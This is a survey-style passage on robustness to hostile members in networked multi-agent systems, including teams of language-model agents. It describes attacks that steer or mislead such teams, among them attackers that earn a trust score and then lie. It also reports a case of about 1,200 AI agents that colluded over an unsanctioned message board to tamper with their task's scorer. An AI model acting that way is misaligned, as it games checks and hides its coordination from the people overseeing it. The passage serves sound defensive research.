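The guarantee is still much stronger than earlier ones. A previous result by Wu and colleagues requires 8b√H to be at most μ₂, where H is the number of honest agents. In a fully linked network with 100 honest agents, that result tolerates one hostile agent, while the new rule tolerates 24. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), a related paper, derives robust methods by treating gossip as a way to solve a reformulated version of the optimisation problem, an approach that has already led to faster algorithms for networks without attackers.

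Hostile agents can also stall training by sending nothing. Honest agents that wait for every message would wait forever, so they must proceed when up to b messages are missing. This doubles the requirement to 8b < μ₂. In the second network in the table, the guarantee then covers one hostile neighbour instead of three.

### The role of the spectral gap

A designer can tell from the condition 4b < μ₂ whether the honest agents make progress, but not how fast they do so or how far from the correct mean they may end up. Both depend on the *spectral gap* σ, which is μ₂ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix. This ratio is 1 when every pair of agents is linked and close to 0 in a large ring.

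Write δ for 4b/μ₂, which is below 1 when the practical rule's condition holds. Each round of gossip multiplies the variance among the honest agents by at most

1 − σ(1 − δ).

Without attackers, agents that are all linked to one another can agree in one round. In a ring of 26 agents, σ is about 0.015, so the formula guarantees a reduction of only 1.5 per cent per round.

A slow network also gives the attacker more chances to interfere. A server can bring all participants to the same value in one step, but gossip usually takes many rounds, and hostile agents can shift the honest mean a little in each. Gaucher and colleagues prove that the squared distance it moves in total is at most

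4δ / [σ(1 − δ)²]

times the starting variance. In the second network in the table, with one hostile neighbour per agent, δ is 0.25 and σ is at least 0.62, so this limit is about 2.9 times the starting variance. The honest agents will agree, but the guarantee does not rule out a result further from the correct mean than they were on average at the start. One round always reduces the total error, while further rounds may increase it.

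During training, the agents alternate between gossip and learning from their own data. Part of the resulting error shrinks as training continues. The part that remains is proportional to how much the honest agents' gradients differ, so it disappears when their data are effectively the same. This is also why redundancy removes the conflict between exactness and resilience.

### An attack that splits the network

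An attacker can also use the eigenvector that belongs to μ₂ to choose which way to push each agent. The eigenvector gives each agent a positive or negative number, and the signs typically divide the network into two parts with few links between them. In Gaucher and colleagues' *Spectral Heterogeneity* attack, hostile agents push the honest agents in the two parts in opposite directions. An older attack, Dissensus, pushes each agent away from its neighbours, which does the most damage in the next round without accounting for later rounds.

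Gaucher and colleagues tested both on the second network in the table, where 26 honest agents learned to recognise handwritten digits over 300 rounds. They varied the number of hostile neighbours from 1 to 11. The new attack did more damage than Dissensus to three existing defences, while the clipping rule held up well. They ran each training experiment only once, so small differences between the defences could be due to chance. Like the omniscient attackers elsewhere in this literature, the attacker has to know the honest network and the honest agents' current parameters.

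### Agents that average their value estimates

In *reinforcement learning*, agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In one cooperative version, each agent observes only its own reward, but the goal is to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent estimates how much reward the team can expect in each situation. It updates this estimate from its own reward, averages the estimate's parameters with its neighbours', and uses the result to adjust its behaviour. The team can then learn to pursue a common goal while its members keep their rewards private.

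Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, prove that one agent can replace the team's goal with its own by skipping the averaging step. The attacker learns from its own reward, which it may also falsify, and sends out the resulting estimates. It acts like a stubborn agent, except that its value changes until it has finished learning. The other agents' estimates converge to the attacker's, and they then adapt their behaviour to an estimate of the attacker's reward.

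Suppose a joint action gives the attacker a reward of 4 and each of its four teammates a reward of −2. The team average is (4 − 8)/5 = −0.8, so an honest team would learn to avoid this action. Under the attack, all five agents come to value it at 4 and learn to choose it.

Figura and colleagues tested the attack with five agents on a 6 × 6 grid. Each agent had a target square, and its reward fell with its distance from the target and with each collision. They trained the team for 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. Without an attack, all five agents learned near-optimal behaviour and reached their targets. With one attacker, only the attacker reached its target in the final positions shown. The attacker's reward depended on its teammates only through collisions, so the objective they had learned gave them no reason to reach their own squares. The proof covers estimates that are linear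 in their parameters, but the test used neural networks, which suggests that the attack works more widely.

### Filtering predictions instead of parameters

Discarding the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging is an obvious but weak defence. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains that an attacker can choose parameters that are each within the normal range but together give a badly wrong estimate.

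For example, suppose agents predict a reward by adding two parameters, and three honest agents hold (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0), so each predicts 10. An attacker sends (10, 10), which gives a prediction of 20. Discarding the highest and lowest value of each parameter leaves 5 and 10, so each parameter averages 7.5 and the resulting prediction is 15.

Figura, Lin and colleagues instead have each agent use its neighbours' parameters to calculate the errors in the neighbours' estimates for the current situation. Each error is a single number, so the agent can discard the extreme ones and average the rest. In the example, comparing the predictions 10, 10, 10 and 20 removes the attacker's influence completely. This works only if all agents build their estimates from the same features of the situation.

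The honest agents' estimates provably converge to a bounded common value if each honest agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust, the same condition as for filtering in general. If the hostile agents also eventually stop changing how they act, the honest agents' behaviour comes close to a local optimum for their own average reward.

This optimum takes the hostile agents' actions as given. Filtering can stop a hostile robot from changing what its teammates are trying to achieve, but if the robot parks in a doorway, the best they can learn is to go around it. The proof also covers only attacks during training, so it does not apply to an agent that cooperates during training and turns hostile afterwards.

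## Teams of language-model agents with a hostile member

The agents described so far follow rules that a designer could write as a formula. In many newer systems, each agent is a *large language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text. The agent reads its neighbours' messages and writes a reply. Its local rule consists of the model, the operator's written instructions (the *prompt*) and the messages it has received.

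The designer has no formula for how far a given message will move a language-model agent, so proofs about averages or best replies do not automatically apply. In an averaging network, a stubborn agent can only repeat its value, and its neighbours give it a weight that the designer chose. A hostile language-model agent can also argue, and if it argues well, the other agents may give it more weight.

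Results also vary by chance. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same team may agree in one run and fail in the next. Researchers have to estimate success rates from repeated runs, and often there are not many. If a team succeeds in 15 runs out of 25, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 41 to 77 per cent.

### Agreeing on a number

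In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave language-model agents a task much like consensus. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. Each round, it sends all the others a proposed number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes to stop or continue. The discussion ends when at least two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The team succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

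If all the agents are honest, they can agree on a number in one round by simply adopting the lowest one proposed. The language models succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without a hostile agent. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16.

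Warning the agents about attackers made them less successful, although no attacker was present. The larger model's success rate fell from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent when the prompt mentioned that hostile agents might be present.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones running the larger model. A hostile agent could send any number and any justification, but had to send the same message to everyone, which makes it malicious rather than Byzantine in the terms used earlier. They report that a single hostile agent made the success rate collapse. Most failures came from running out of time, and the honest agents rarely settled on a number that none of them had started with.

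The hostile agent's vote cannot explain this failure to agree. With nine agents, six votes end the discussion, so the eight honest agents could have ended it themselves. They could also have agreed by using a fixed rule. Since they all see the same nine numbers, they could adopt the median, which lies within the honest range. This rule cannot guarantee success as Berdoz and colleagues define it, because the median might be the hostile agent's own number, but that hardly matters here because the teams mostly failed to agree on anything.

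The experiments cover one hostile strategy and two fairly small models from the same family. The larger model did much better, so stronger models may well do better still. However, Anand and Pappas (2026) also find in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that language-model agents fail to agree in settings where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists. Running more rounds or changing the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are, did not remove the problem. Adding a classical filter to the agents improved agreement, by an amount that depended on how robust the network already was. This suggests that much of the weakness lies in the rule the agents follow, which a designer can change.

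### When weak agents stand in for hostile ones

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They find that teams of language models are more reliable than teams of traditional agents, and can work even when six members out of seven are hostile. Their tests use ten maths problems and ten questions about safety, which they chose because a strong model tends to get them right and a weak one wrong. Some of their results are:

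| Network | Hostile traditional agents | Traditional team correct | Hostile language models | Language-model team correct, maths | Language-model team correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 of 7 | 100% | 6 of 7 | 70% | 20% |
| Every pair linked | 3 of 7 | 100% | 6 of 7 | 90% | 80% |
| Star, hostile centre | 2 of 7 | 100% | 6 of 7 | 80% | 10% |
| Star, honest centre | 2 of 7 | 100% | 6 of 7 | 90% | 90% |

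The table compares teams with very different numbers of hostile agents. Zheng and colleagues justify this by reporting that the traditional teams' accuracy drops to zero once more than two or three members are hostile. But the traditional agents are given answers that they never revise, so if five of seven start with the right answer, 71.4 per cent are correct both before and after the exchange. Such a team can only decide by counting votes, so it fails once wrong answers get the most votes.

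The "hostile" language models receive the same instructions to solve the problem as the honest agent, so they are not really hostile either. They are copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini that plays the honest agent. In the fully linked network, 62.9 per cent of the agents' first answers to the maths problems were correct, or 4.4 out of seven on average. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six others must have been right about 57 per cent of the time. The right answer often had a majority before any discussion began.

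The maths result therefore shows that a team can tolerate weak members, but it provides little evidence about how the team would handle an attacker trying to mislead it. The two studies also define success differently. In the maths study, an agent can check a neighbour's answer by working out the problem. In the other, the agents have to agree on a number, and 17 is as good as 32. Language models may be fairly good at spotting a wrong answer but still poor at agreeing on an arbitrary one.

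Zheng and colleagues also propose a defence in which agents give more weight to answers held with high confidence. In one version, each agent states its own confidence. In the other, a small classifier trained on earlier right and wrong answers estimates confidence from the model's internal activity as it answers. The second version faced a harder test, in which only one agent in seven began with the right answer, but the agents still chose the right answer to all ten questions in every network. However, this version requires the operator to have access to the internal activity of every agent's model, and an attacker who runs their own software could supply false readings.

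### A model of stubborn opinions

Although no formula governs how a language model responds to an argument, a formula may still describe the result well. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, borrow one from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which extends repeated averaging to people who never quite let go of their first opinion. An agent's belief bᵢ(t) is a list of the probabilities it gives to each possible answer at round t, and sᵢ is its initial belief. The belief changes as follows:

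bᵢ(t + 1) = θsᵢ + (1 − θ)[ρbᵢ(t) + (1 − ρ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here θ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, ρ is its reluctance to change its current one, and wᵢⱼ is the attention it gives to agent j. When θ = 0, the model is ordinary averaging, which a single stubborn agent can control. If the honest agents have a positive θ, they always keep part of their initial beliefs.

Once beliefs stop changing, each honest agent's final belief is a mixture of its initial belief and its neighbours' final beliefs. The neighbours' share of the mixture is

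ψ = (1 − θ)(1 − ρ) / [1 − (1 − θ)ρ].

With θ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, for example, ψ is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

Abedini and colleagues work out how much a stubborn attacker contributes to the average final belief of all n agents, including itself. They compare a fully linked network with a star, whose central agent they call the *hub* and whose outer agents they call *leaves*. Many teams have this shape because one agent coordinates the rest. If w is the attention that the attacker gets from each honest agent that hears it directly, its shares are:

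hub: [1 + (n − 1)ψ] / n

full network: [1 + (n − 1)ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w))] / n

leaf: [1 + ψw(1 + (n − 2)ψ) / (1 − ψ²(1 − w))] / n

In the hub formula w does not appear, because the leaves hear nobody else.

Take a full network of six agents with ψ = 2/3 and w = 0.2. The attacker is certain of a wrong answer, to which the five honest agents initially give no probability. Let B be the weighted average of everyone's final belief in that answer. The attacker contributes 0.2 to B, and the honest agents, who each end at (2/3)B, contribute 0.8 × (2/3)B. Solving

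B = 0.2 + 0.8 × (2/3)B

gives B ≈ 0.43, so each honest agent ends up giving the wrong answer a probability of about 0.29. The average over all six agents is (1 + 5 × 0.29)/6, or about 0.40, as the formula predicts.

Applying the same formulas to other positions, and to a team of 101, gives these results when agents pay equal attention to all their neighbours:

| Attacker's position | Honest agents' final belief in the wrong answer, n = 6 | Attacker's share, n = 6 | Attacker's share, n = 101 |
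|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Full network | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Leaf | 0.21 at the hub, 0.14 at the leaves | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Adding honest agents reduces an attacker's influence in a fully connected network or at a leaf of a star network, but hardly affects an attacker at the hub. A persuasive attacker can regain some of the lost influence by attracting more attention. In the team of six, an attacker in a fully connected network contributes more than half of the result if every agent gives it over a third of their attention. An attacker at a leaf does so if the hub gives it over 71 per cent.

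Greater attachment to initial beliefs protects honest agents by lowering ψ. But it also prevents them from agreeing fully, even without an attack, and makes an honest agent that starts with a wrong answer hold on to it longer.

### How well the model fits

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on teams of agents using six language models, with 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. The agents discussed each question for ten rounds and reported their beliefs as probabilities after each round. The researchers then fitted the model's parameters to these beliefs. The fitted model accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the language model and task.

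The equations fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh still accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in the last three. This result is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after the seventh round might also score well.

The comparison of network positions is a stronger test, since the model predicts a definite order for them. In each team of six, the hostile agent received a randomly chosen wrong answer and defended it throughout. Abedini and colleagues used only questions that every honest agent ends up answering correctly when there is no attacker. They measured the proportion of honest agents that started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. Averaged over all the language models, this was 65 per cent with the attacker at the hub, 33 per cent in the full network and 24 per cent with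 the attacker at a leaf, which is the order the formulas predict.

### Trust scores from a central owner

Abedini and colleagues' main defence is to reduce the attention that agents give to a suspected attacker. The system's owner first asks all agents ten warm-up questions to which it knows the answers. The owner squares each agent's accuracy to get a trust score, so an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.64. It then attaches these scores to the agents' messages and tells the recipients to rely on the scores more than on a simple majority.

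An attacker that knows about the warm-up can answer those questions correctly and start lying afterwards. To counter this, the owner can also check a random fifth of the later questions and update the scores. The table shows the percentage of honest agents that the attacker led from a right answer to a wrong one:

| Language model | No defence | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, attacker earns trust first | Warm-up and later checks, attacker earns trust first |
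|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

The warm-up works well against an attacker that lies from the start, but it is much worse than no defence against one that earns trust first, because the honest agents have been told to believe the attacker. Later checks undo most of this harm, and Abedini and colleagues call them an effective countermeasure. But for three of the five models, the agents would still have done better without trust scores.

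The defence also depends on an owner who knows the answers to some of the team's real questions and can attach scores to every message. An attacker that lied only about questions the owner could not check would keep its high score.

### Scoring answers at the receiving end

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a defence with no owner, which they call *Self-Anchored Consensus*. It adapts the idea behind W-MSR to written answers. Answers have no natural order from low to high, so each agent creates one by scoring them. In each round, it does the following:

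1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It uses its own language model to score each neighbour's answer between 0 and 1 for correctness.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It writes a new answer after reading the remaining ones and their scores, and may keep its old answer if none is better.

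The receiver does the scoring because a hostile sender can lie about its own confidence. Zheng and colleagues' method is open to this when agents state their confidence themselves. To exploit it, Lee and colleagues had hostile agents send a weak model's answers and claim complete confidence. They compared the two methods on teams of seven, most of which had four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one hostile one. The results below are for fully linked teams:

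| Questions | Strong model | Strong agents' accuracy, using stated confidence | Strong agents' accuracy, using receivers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500, a larger maths set | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
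| HMMT-25, competition maths | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

In the last test, three agents were hostile, and the honest agents were all strong enough to solve every problem alone. Under the confidence-based method, the honest agents still adopted false answers to nine out of ten problems. When the team used receivers' scores instead, they kept most of their accuracy.

These are large gains over the other method, but in four of the five tests the strong agents were slightly less accurate after the exchange than before it. The weak honest agents benefited most, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 42 to 55 per cent. The method also requires 91 language-model calls per question for a team of seven over six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once and the team votes.

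### What the network condition guarantees

Lee and colleagues design their networks to be (F + 1)-robust, a weaker requirement than the (2F + 1)-robustness that guarantees agreement under W-MSR with F hostile neighbours. The weaker requirement ensures that every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer remains after filtering. They also prove that some agent can reach all the others through the remaining links.

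But that connecting agent may be the hostile one, like A1 in the earlier example of two groups of four. Once filtering has removed the other links between the groups, honest agents in one group can learn from those in the other only through the attacker.

The guarantee about quality is similarly limited. If a reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it would give to any reliable agent's answer. The agent assigns these scores itself, so, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, an overconfident agent that marks down correct answers will discard them and remain wrong.

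Their experiments provide little evidence about how the shape of the network matters. With F = 3, the networks of seven agents must be 4-robust, which requires at least 18 of the 21 possible links by the formula in the previous section on filtering, so the three designs they compare are all close to fully linked. Their hostile agents also repeat a weak model's answers and do not tailor arguments to their targets. A well-argued false answer might earn a higher score.

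### Committed minorities

Scoring answers for correctness does not help when agents have to choose between equally good conventions, as in the coordination game. The closest experiment with language models is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), where agents play a *naming game*. At each step, two agents drawn at random from the whole population each pick a letter from a list. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters, typically five, and does not know that it belongs to a larger population.

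Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters agreed on one letter, usually within 15 population rounds. When only two letters were available, agents showed no clear preference in their first choice, but the population still tended to settle on a particular letter, called the *strong* convention. With Llama-3.1-70B, for example, an agent that had tried M and then Q and failed both times went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had tried them in the opposite order went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. An operator who tested single agents without memory would miss this bias.

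To test an established convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues started everyone on one letter and introduced a *committed minority* that always used the other. The committed agents resemble the fixed agents in the coordination game. Once the committed group was large enough, everyone else adopted its letter. The size required ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, and was smaller when the population started on the weak convention. Some Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents.

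The payoffs favor neither letter, so the payoff gain α is zero. The models' own bias has a similar effect, making one convention harder to displace. Unlike α, which a designer chooses, this bias depends on the model and the words and may be unknown until someone measures it. For most models, the researchers counted a takeover only if it happened within 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

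Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, place language-model agents on networks. Running 10,000 language models would cost too much, so they use tables that record each of four models' probability of choosing one word over the other after every possible sequence of recent encounters. Each simulated agent therefore follows a fixed random rule, which earlier checks found to reproduce the live models' behaviour closely.

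On the most uneven network tested, where a few agents have many more links than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links. The difference arises largely because agents with more links take part in more encounters. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 links each, against an average of 8.6. In most of the simulations, a randomly chosen link determines who meets, so these agents fill 2.5 × 55/8.6, or about 16 per cent, of the places in encounters. The 35 per cent with the fewest links, four or five each, fill a similar share. The number of contacts an attacker's agents have might therefore be a better measure of the threat to a network than the number of agents the attacker controls.

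Density usually helped the defenders, as in the coordination game, but not for every model. The table gives the median share of randomly placed agents needed to overturn the strong convention:

| Model | Four neighbours each | Every pair linked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 24% |

For Llama the order is reversed, so an operator cannot assume that adding links will protect a team without testing its particular model.

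These thresholds also assume that agents communicate only over the network the operator planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a case in August 2026 in which agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board. As Passaro and colleagues summarise it, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the program that scored their task. No outside attacker was involved, and the agents influenced one another through a channel that a map of their intended links would not have shown.

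## Comparing a central controller with distributed control

Many of the attacks described so far succeed because no agent sees the whole system. A central controller might resist these attacks better, but it has weaknesses of its own that an attacker can target. Agents that follow local rules may also do worse than a good controller even when nobody attacks them, so a comparison has to separate this loss from the harm that hostile agents add.

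### The loss without an attacker

The *price of anarchy* compares the worst outcome that self-interested agents might settle on with the best they could achieve. Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, define it as

(total value of the worst Nash equilibrium) / (highest possible total value).

A price of anarchy of 1 means no loss, and lower values are worse. On a ring, "all x" and "all y" are the only equilibria of the coordination game, so the price is 1/(1 + α), or about 0.67 when α = 0.5. An honest controller avoids this loss by setting every agent to x. Log-linear learning also avoids it in the long run, but at high β, agents that start on y may take far too long to switch to x.

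### When one agent loses sight of another

Local rules also depend on agents being able to observe the information they need. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, study an agent that can no longer observe one other agent's action. For each of its own actions, the agent knows the payoff it would get for each action the hidden agent might take, and it must combine these payoffs into a single estimate, such as the lowest, the highest or the average. The main requirement is that if two actions' possible payoffs are each sorted from lowest to highest, and one action's payoff is higher at every position, that action must also get the higher estimate.

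The failure can be severe even when the hidden agent hardly matters to the agent that loses sight of it. Brown and colleagues call an agent *ε-inconsequential* to another if its choice never changes the other's payoff by more than ε. They prove that, however small ε is, there is a game in which one agent losing sight of an ε-inconsequential agent reduces the system's score from 1 to ε or less, whatever estimation method the first agent uses.

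Their example has three agents. Agent 1 chooses a row, agent 2 a column and agent 3 a level. Agents 2 and 3 each receive the system's score as their payoff. Taking 0.01 as the unit in their construction gives these values for the two rows that matter at level 0:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's payoff in row 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Agent 1's payoff in row 1 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
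| System's score in row 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| System's score in row 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Agent 2 does best with column 0, whichever row agent 1 picks. If agent 1 can see that choice, it picks row 0, and the system scores 1. If it can't, it has to compare all the values in row 0 (0.94, 0.97 and 1.00) with those in row 1 (0.95, 0.98 and 1.01). Each value in row 1 is higher than the one at the same position in row 0, so agent 1 picks row 1 under any permitted estimate, and the score falls to 0.98.

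Agent 3 then moves to level 1, where row 1 scores 0.99. But the payoffs at level 1 are shifted by one row, so agent 1 prefers row 2, and the score falls to 0.97. At every level, agent 1's move lowers the score by 0.02 and agent 3's move raises it by 0.01. At level 92, the last one, the score is 0.06, although agent 2 could never have changed agent 1's payoff by more than 0.06.

A central controller that knew the payoffs would choose row 0, column 0 and level 0. The distributed system fails because agent 3 keeps adapting to agent 1's mistake and cannot correct it. Random mistakes do not help, since Brown and colleagues show that log-linear learning reaches the same outcome when β is large.

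### What limits the harm

Using the system's score as every agent's payoff gives some protection. If an agent that can no longer observe another assumes the highest possible payoff, the best joint action remains an equilibrium. But log-linear learning may still settle on a much worse joint action.

Hiding the inconsequential agent from everyone can solve this problem. If all the other agents share the same payoff and assume the best about the hidden agent, they make consistent choices and none of them adapts to one agent's mistake, so the long-run score is within ε of the maximum. Brown and colleagues suggest that cutting an unreliable agent's links in advance might be worthwhile, though they stop short of recommending it.

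Small games are also safer. If the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, and there are N joint actions, log-linear learning keeps the score at or above

1 − 8ε(N − 1)

in the limit of large β. With three agents, two actions each and ε = 0.01, this guarantees 0.44. With ten such agents, ε has to be below about 0.00012 before the formula guarantees anything at all. The example with 93 levels has 26,226 joint actions.

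A designer can also check whether the estimate leads agent 1 towards actions that are good for the system. When the original game has only one equilibrium, it remains an equilibrium if every action the estimate ranks highest also gives the system its highest score when agent 2 makes the best choice for the system. However, agent 1 may not know enough about the system's score to construct such an estimate.

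### How fragile the worst cases are

Seaton and Brown find that a small change can remove the worst outcomes in their *coverage games*. In these games, each agent picks one resource from its own list, as when cameras choose which places to watch. The total value is the combined value of all resources that at least one agent picks, and each agent's payoff is what it adds to that total. With full information, the price of anarchy is at least 1/2.

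If k agents cannot see the others and behave as if they were alone, the guarantee falls to 1/(k + 1) of the best possible total. Suppose k is ten, and each of these agents is a camera that can watch either a gate worth 1 or a separate place of its own worth 0.99. An eleventh camera can watch only the gate. All eleven watch the gate, for a total of 1, although they could have achieved 10.9 if the ten had watched their own places.

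This failure depends on a near-tie. If each private place were worth just over 1, the ten cameras would watch those instead, and the loss would disappear. Seaton and Brown define a game's distance D as the smallest total increase in resource values that gives it an optimal equilibrium. They prove that the price of anarchy is at least

the smaller of 1/2 and 1/(k + 1 − D).

In the example, D is 0.1, and the bound is exactly 1/10.9. If the private places were worth 0.5 each, D would be 5 and all the cameras would still watch the gate, but the best possible total would be only 6.

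In simulations of one of these worst cases, a moderate amount of randomness helped agents using log-linear learning. They achieved about 46 per cent of the best total, compared with about 9 per cent with almost no randomness, because they sometimes tried the slightly less valuable resources. With more randomness, they wasted time on worthless resources.

Seaton and Brown conclude that the lowest values occur only in a small class of these games. Their theorem shows that such cases are fragile, but not that they are rare. Near-ties could be common in a system with many similar resources, and an attacker who can alter the values slightly could create them. The theorem also does not cover the three-agent game with levels, which is not a coverage game.

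### What hostile agents add

Thomas Moscibroda, Stefan Schmid and Roger Wattenhofer introduced the *price of malice* in *When Selfish Meets Evil* (2006) to isolate the harm that hostile agents do. It is the honest agents' total cost in the worst equilibrium with hostile agents, divided by their total cost in the worst equilibrium without hostile agents. A ratio above 1 means that hostile agents raise this worst-case cost.

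One example is a *virus inoculation game*. Each computer either pays for protection or risks infection. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads through unprotected neighbours. Hostile computers falsely report that they are protected.

Moscibroda and colleagues use a grid, but a ring of 12 computers is easier to work through. Suppose protection costs 1 and infection costs 3. A computer in a connected group of s unprotected ones catches the virus with probability s/12, so it expects to lose s/4. It will therefore go without protection in a group of up to four. The total costs are:

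| Situation | Total cost to honest computers |
|---|---|
| Best arrangement, no hostile computer | 7.5 |
| Worst equilibrium, no hostile computer | 12 |
| Worst equilibrium, one unsuspected hostile computer | 20.25 |
| Worst equilibrium, one hostile computer that everyone fears | 10.25 |

An unsuspected hostile computer does the most damage when it sits between two groups of four and joins them into a group of nine. The price of malice is then 20.25/12, or about 1.7.

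In the last row, the honest computers know that one of the others is lying about its protection, and each plans for the worst case. They avoid groups of more than three, because the liar could turn a group of three into a group of four. The total cost is lower than with no hostile computer, because self-interested computers buy too little protection when they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, and the extra caution makes up for some of this. Moscibroda and colleagues likewise found that hostile players can improve the overall result when the others are highly risk-averse.

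Warning agents about possible attackers does not always help. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, it made language-model agents less likely to agree on a number.

An honest controller would do better than either group of self-interested computers. It would protect every second computer, for a total cost of 7.5. If one computer secretly ignored an order to install protection, the total cost to the other 11 would still be 7.5.

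### The controller's own weaknesses

All of this assumes that the controller is working, honest and well informed. If it fails, no agent receives instructions, which makes it a *single point of failure*. The operator can run several copies and have the agents follow the majority, which turns the controller into a small distributed system. With three copies, two honest ones can outvote a hostile one if they start with the same information. But a hostile agent can send the copies different reports. Without signatures, it then takes at least four copies to agree on what the agent reported if one of them is Byzantine, by Pease and colleagues' result.

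A central controller also depends on what the agents tell it, so the false-cost attack on distributed optimisation works on it. Impostors can deceive it too. Suppose the controller chooses the conventions that maximise the total payoff on its map of the network, which includes the impostors as ordinary members that always play y. Each matching link gives a payoff to the agents at both ends, so this total is exactly twice the altered potential Φ_S. The controller therefore immediately chooses the joint action that log-linear learning favours in the long run. On a ring of ten with α = 0.3, four well-placed impostors would make the controller order everyone to play y.

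A reliable list of members would prevent this by letting the controller leave the impostors out of its calculation. The operator could also give each distributed agent a list of its real neighbours. The protection here comes from knowing who belongs to the system, which does not require central control.

### The same ring under both kinds of control

On a ring with an even number of agents and α = 0.5, a captured controller can reduce efficiency to 0 by ordering agents to alternate between x and y, so that no two neighbours match. This is a simple calculation rather than a published result. Impostors acting on log-linear learners cannot push efficiency below about 0.52 on a large ring, a lower bound that Paarporn and colleagues derive for attacks that produce stochastically stable states.

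This comparison favours distributed control because an attacker that captures the controller sets every agent's action, while an impostor only influences an agent's choice. An attacker could also bring efficiency to 0 under distributed control, but only by fixing the actions of all the agents. An agent that is still free to choose its best reply can always match at least one neighbour, so even with nine agents fixed in a ring of ten, efficiency stays at about 13 per cent or more.

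An attacker who captures one machine can do more damage if that machine is the central controller, because efficiency can then fall to 0. If the attacker instead captures one distributed agent on the ring of ten and fixes it on y, the other nine still settle on x in the long run. Only the captured agent's two links lose their value, so efficiency is 80 per cent of what it was before the attack.

If agents repeatedly average their values, however, one stubborn agent brings the entire network to its own value, whereas an honest controller could limit that agent's influence by taking the median of the reports. Whether distributed control contains a captured agent or spreads its influence therefore depends on the local rule.

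Which system does better also depends on the chance of capture. Suppose an attacker is certain to hold the distributed ring's efficiency at 0.52, while a central controller has an efficiency of 1 normally and 0 if captured. The controller then does better on average if the chance of capture is below about 48 per cent. An operator who cannot tolerate a total collapse might still prefer the distributed system.

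### Detecting an attack

Anguluri, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove in *Centralized Versus Decentralized Detection of Attacks in Stochastic Interconnected Systems* that either a centralized or a decentralized detector can be better at detecting attacks, even though the centralized detector has a model of the whole system.

The decentralised design divides a system into connected areas, each with its own detector. Each local detector uses a model of its own area but has no information about the signals arriving from the others. The decentralised system raises an alarm if any local detector does. The centralised detector uses the same measurements, with a model that also covers how the areas affect one another.

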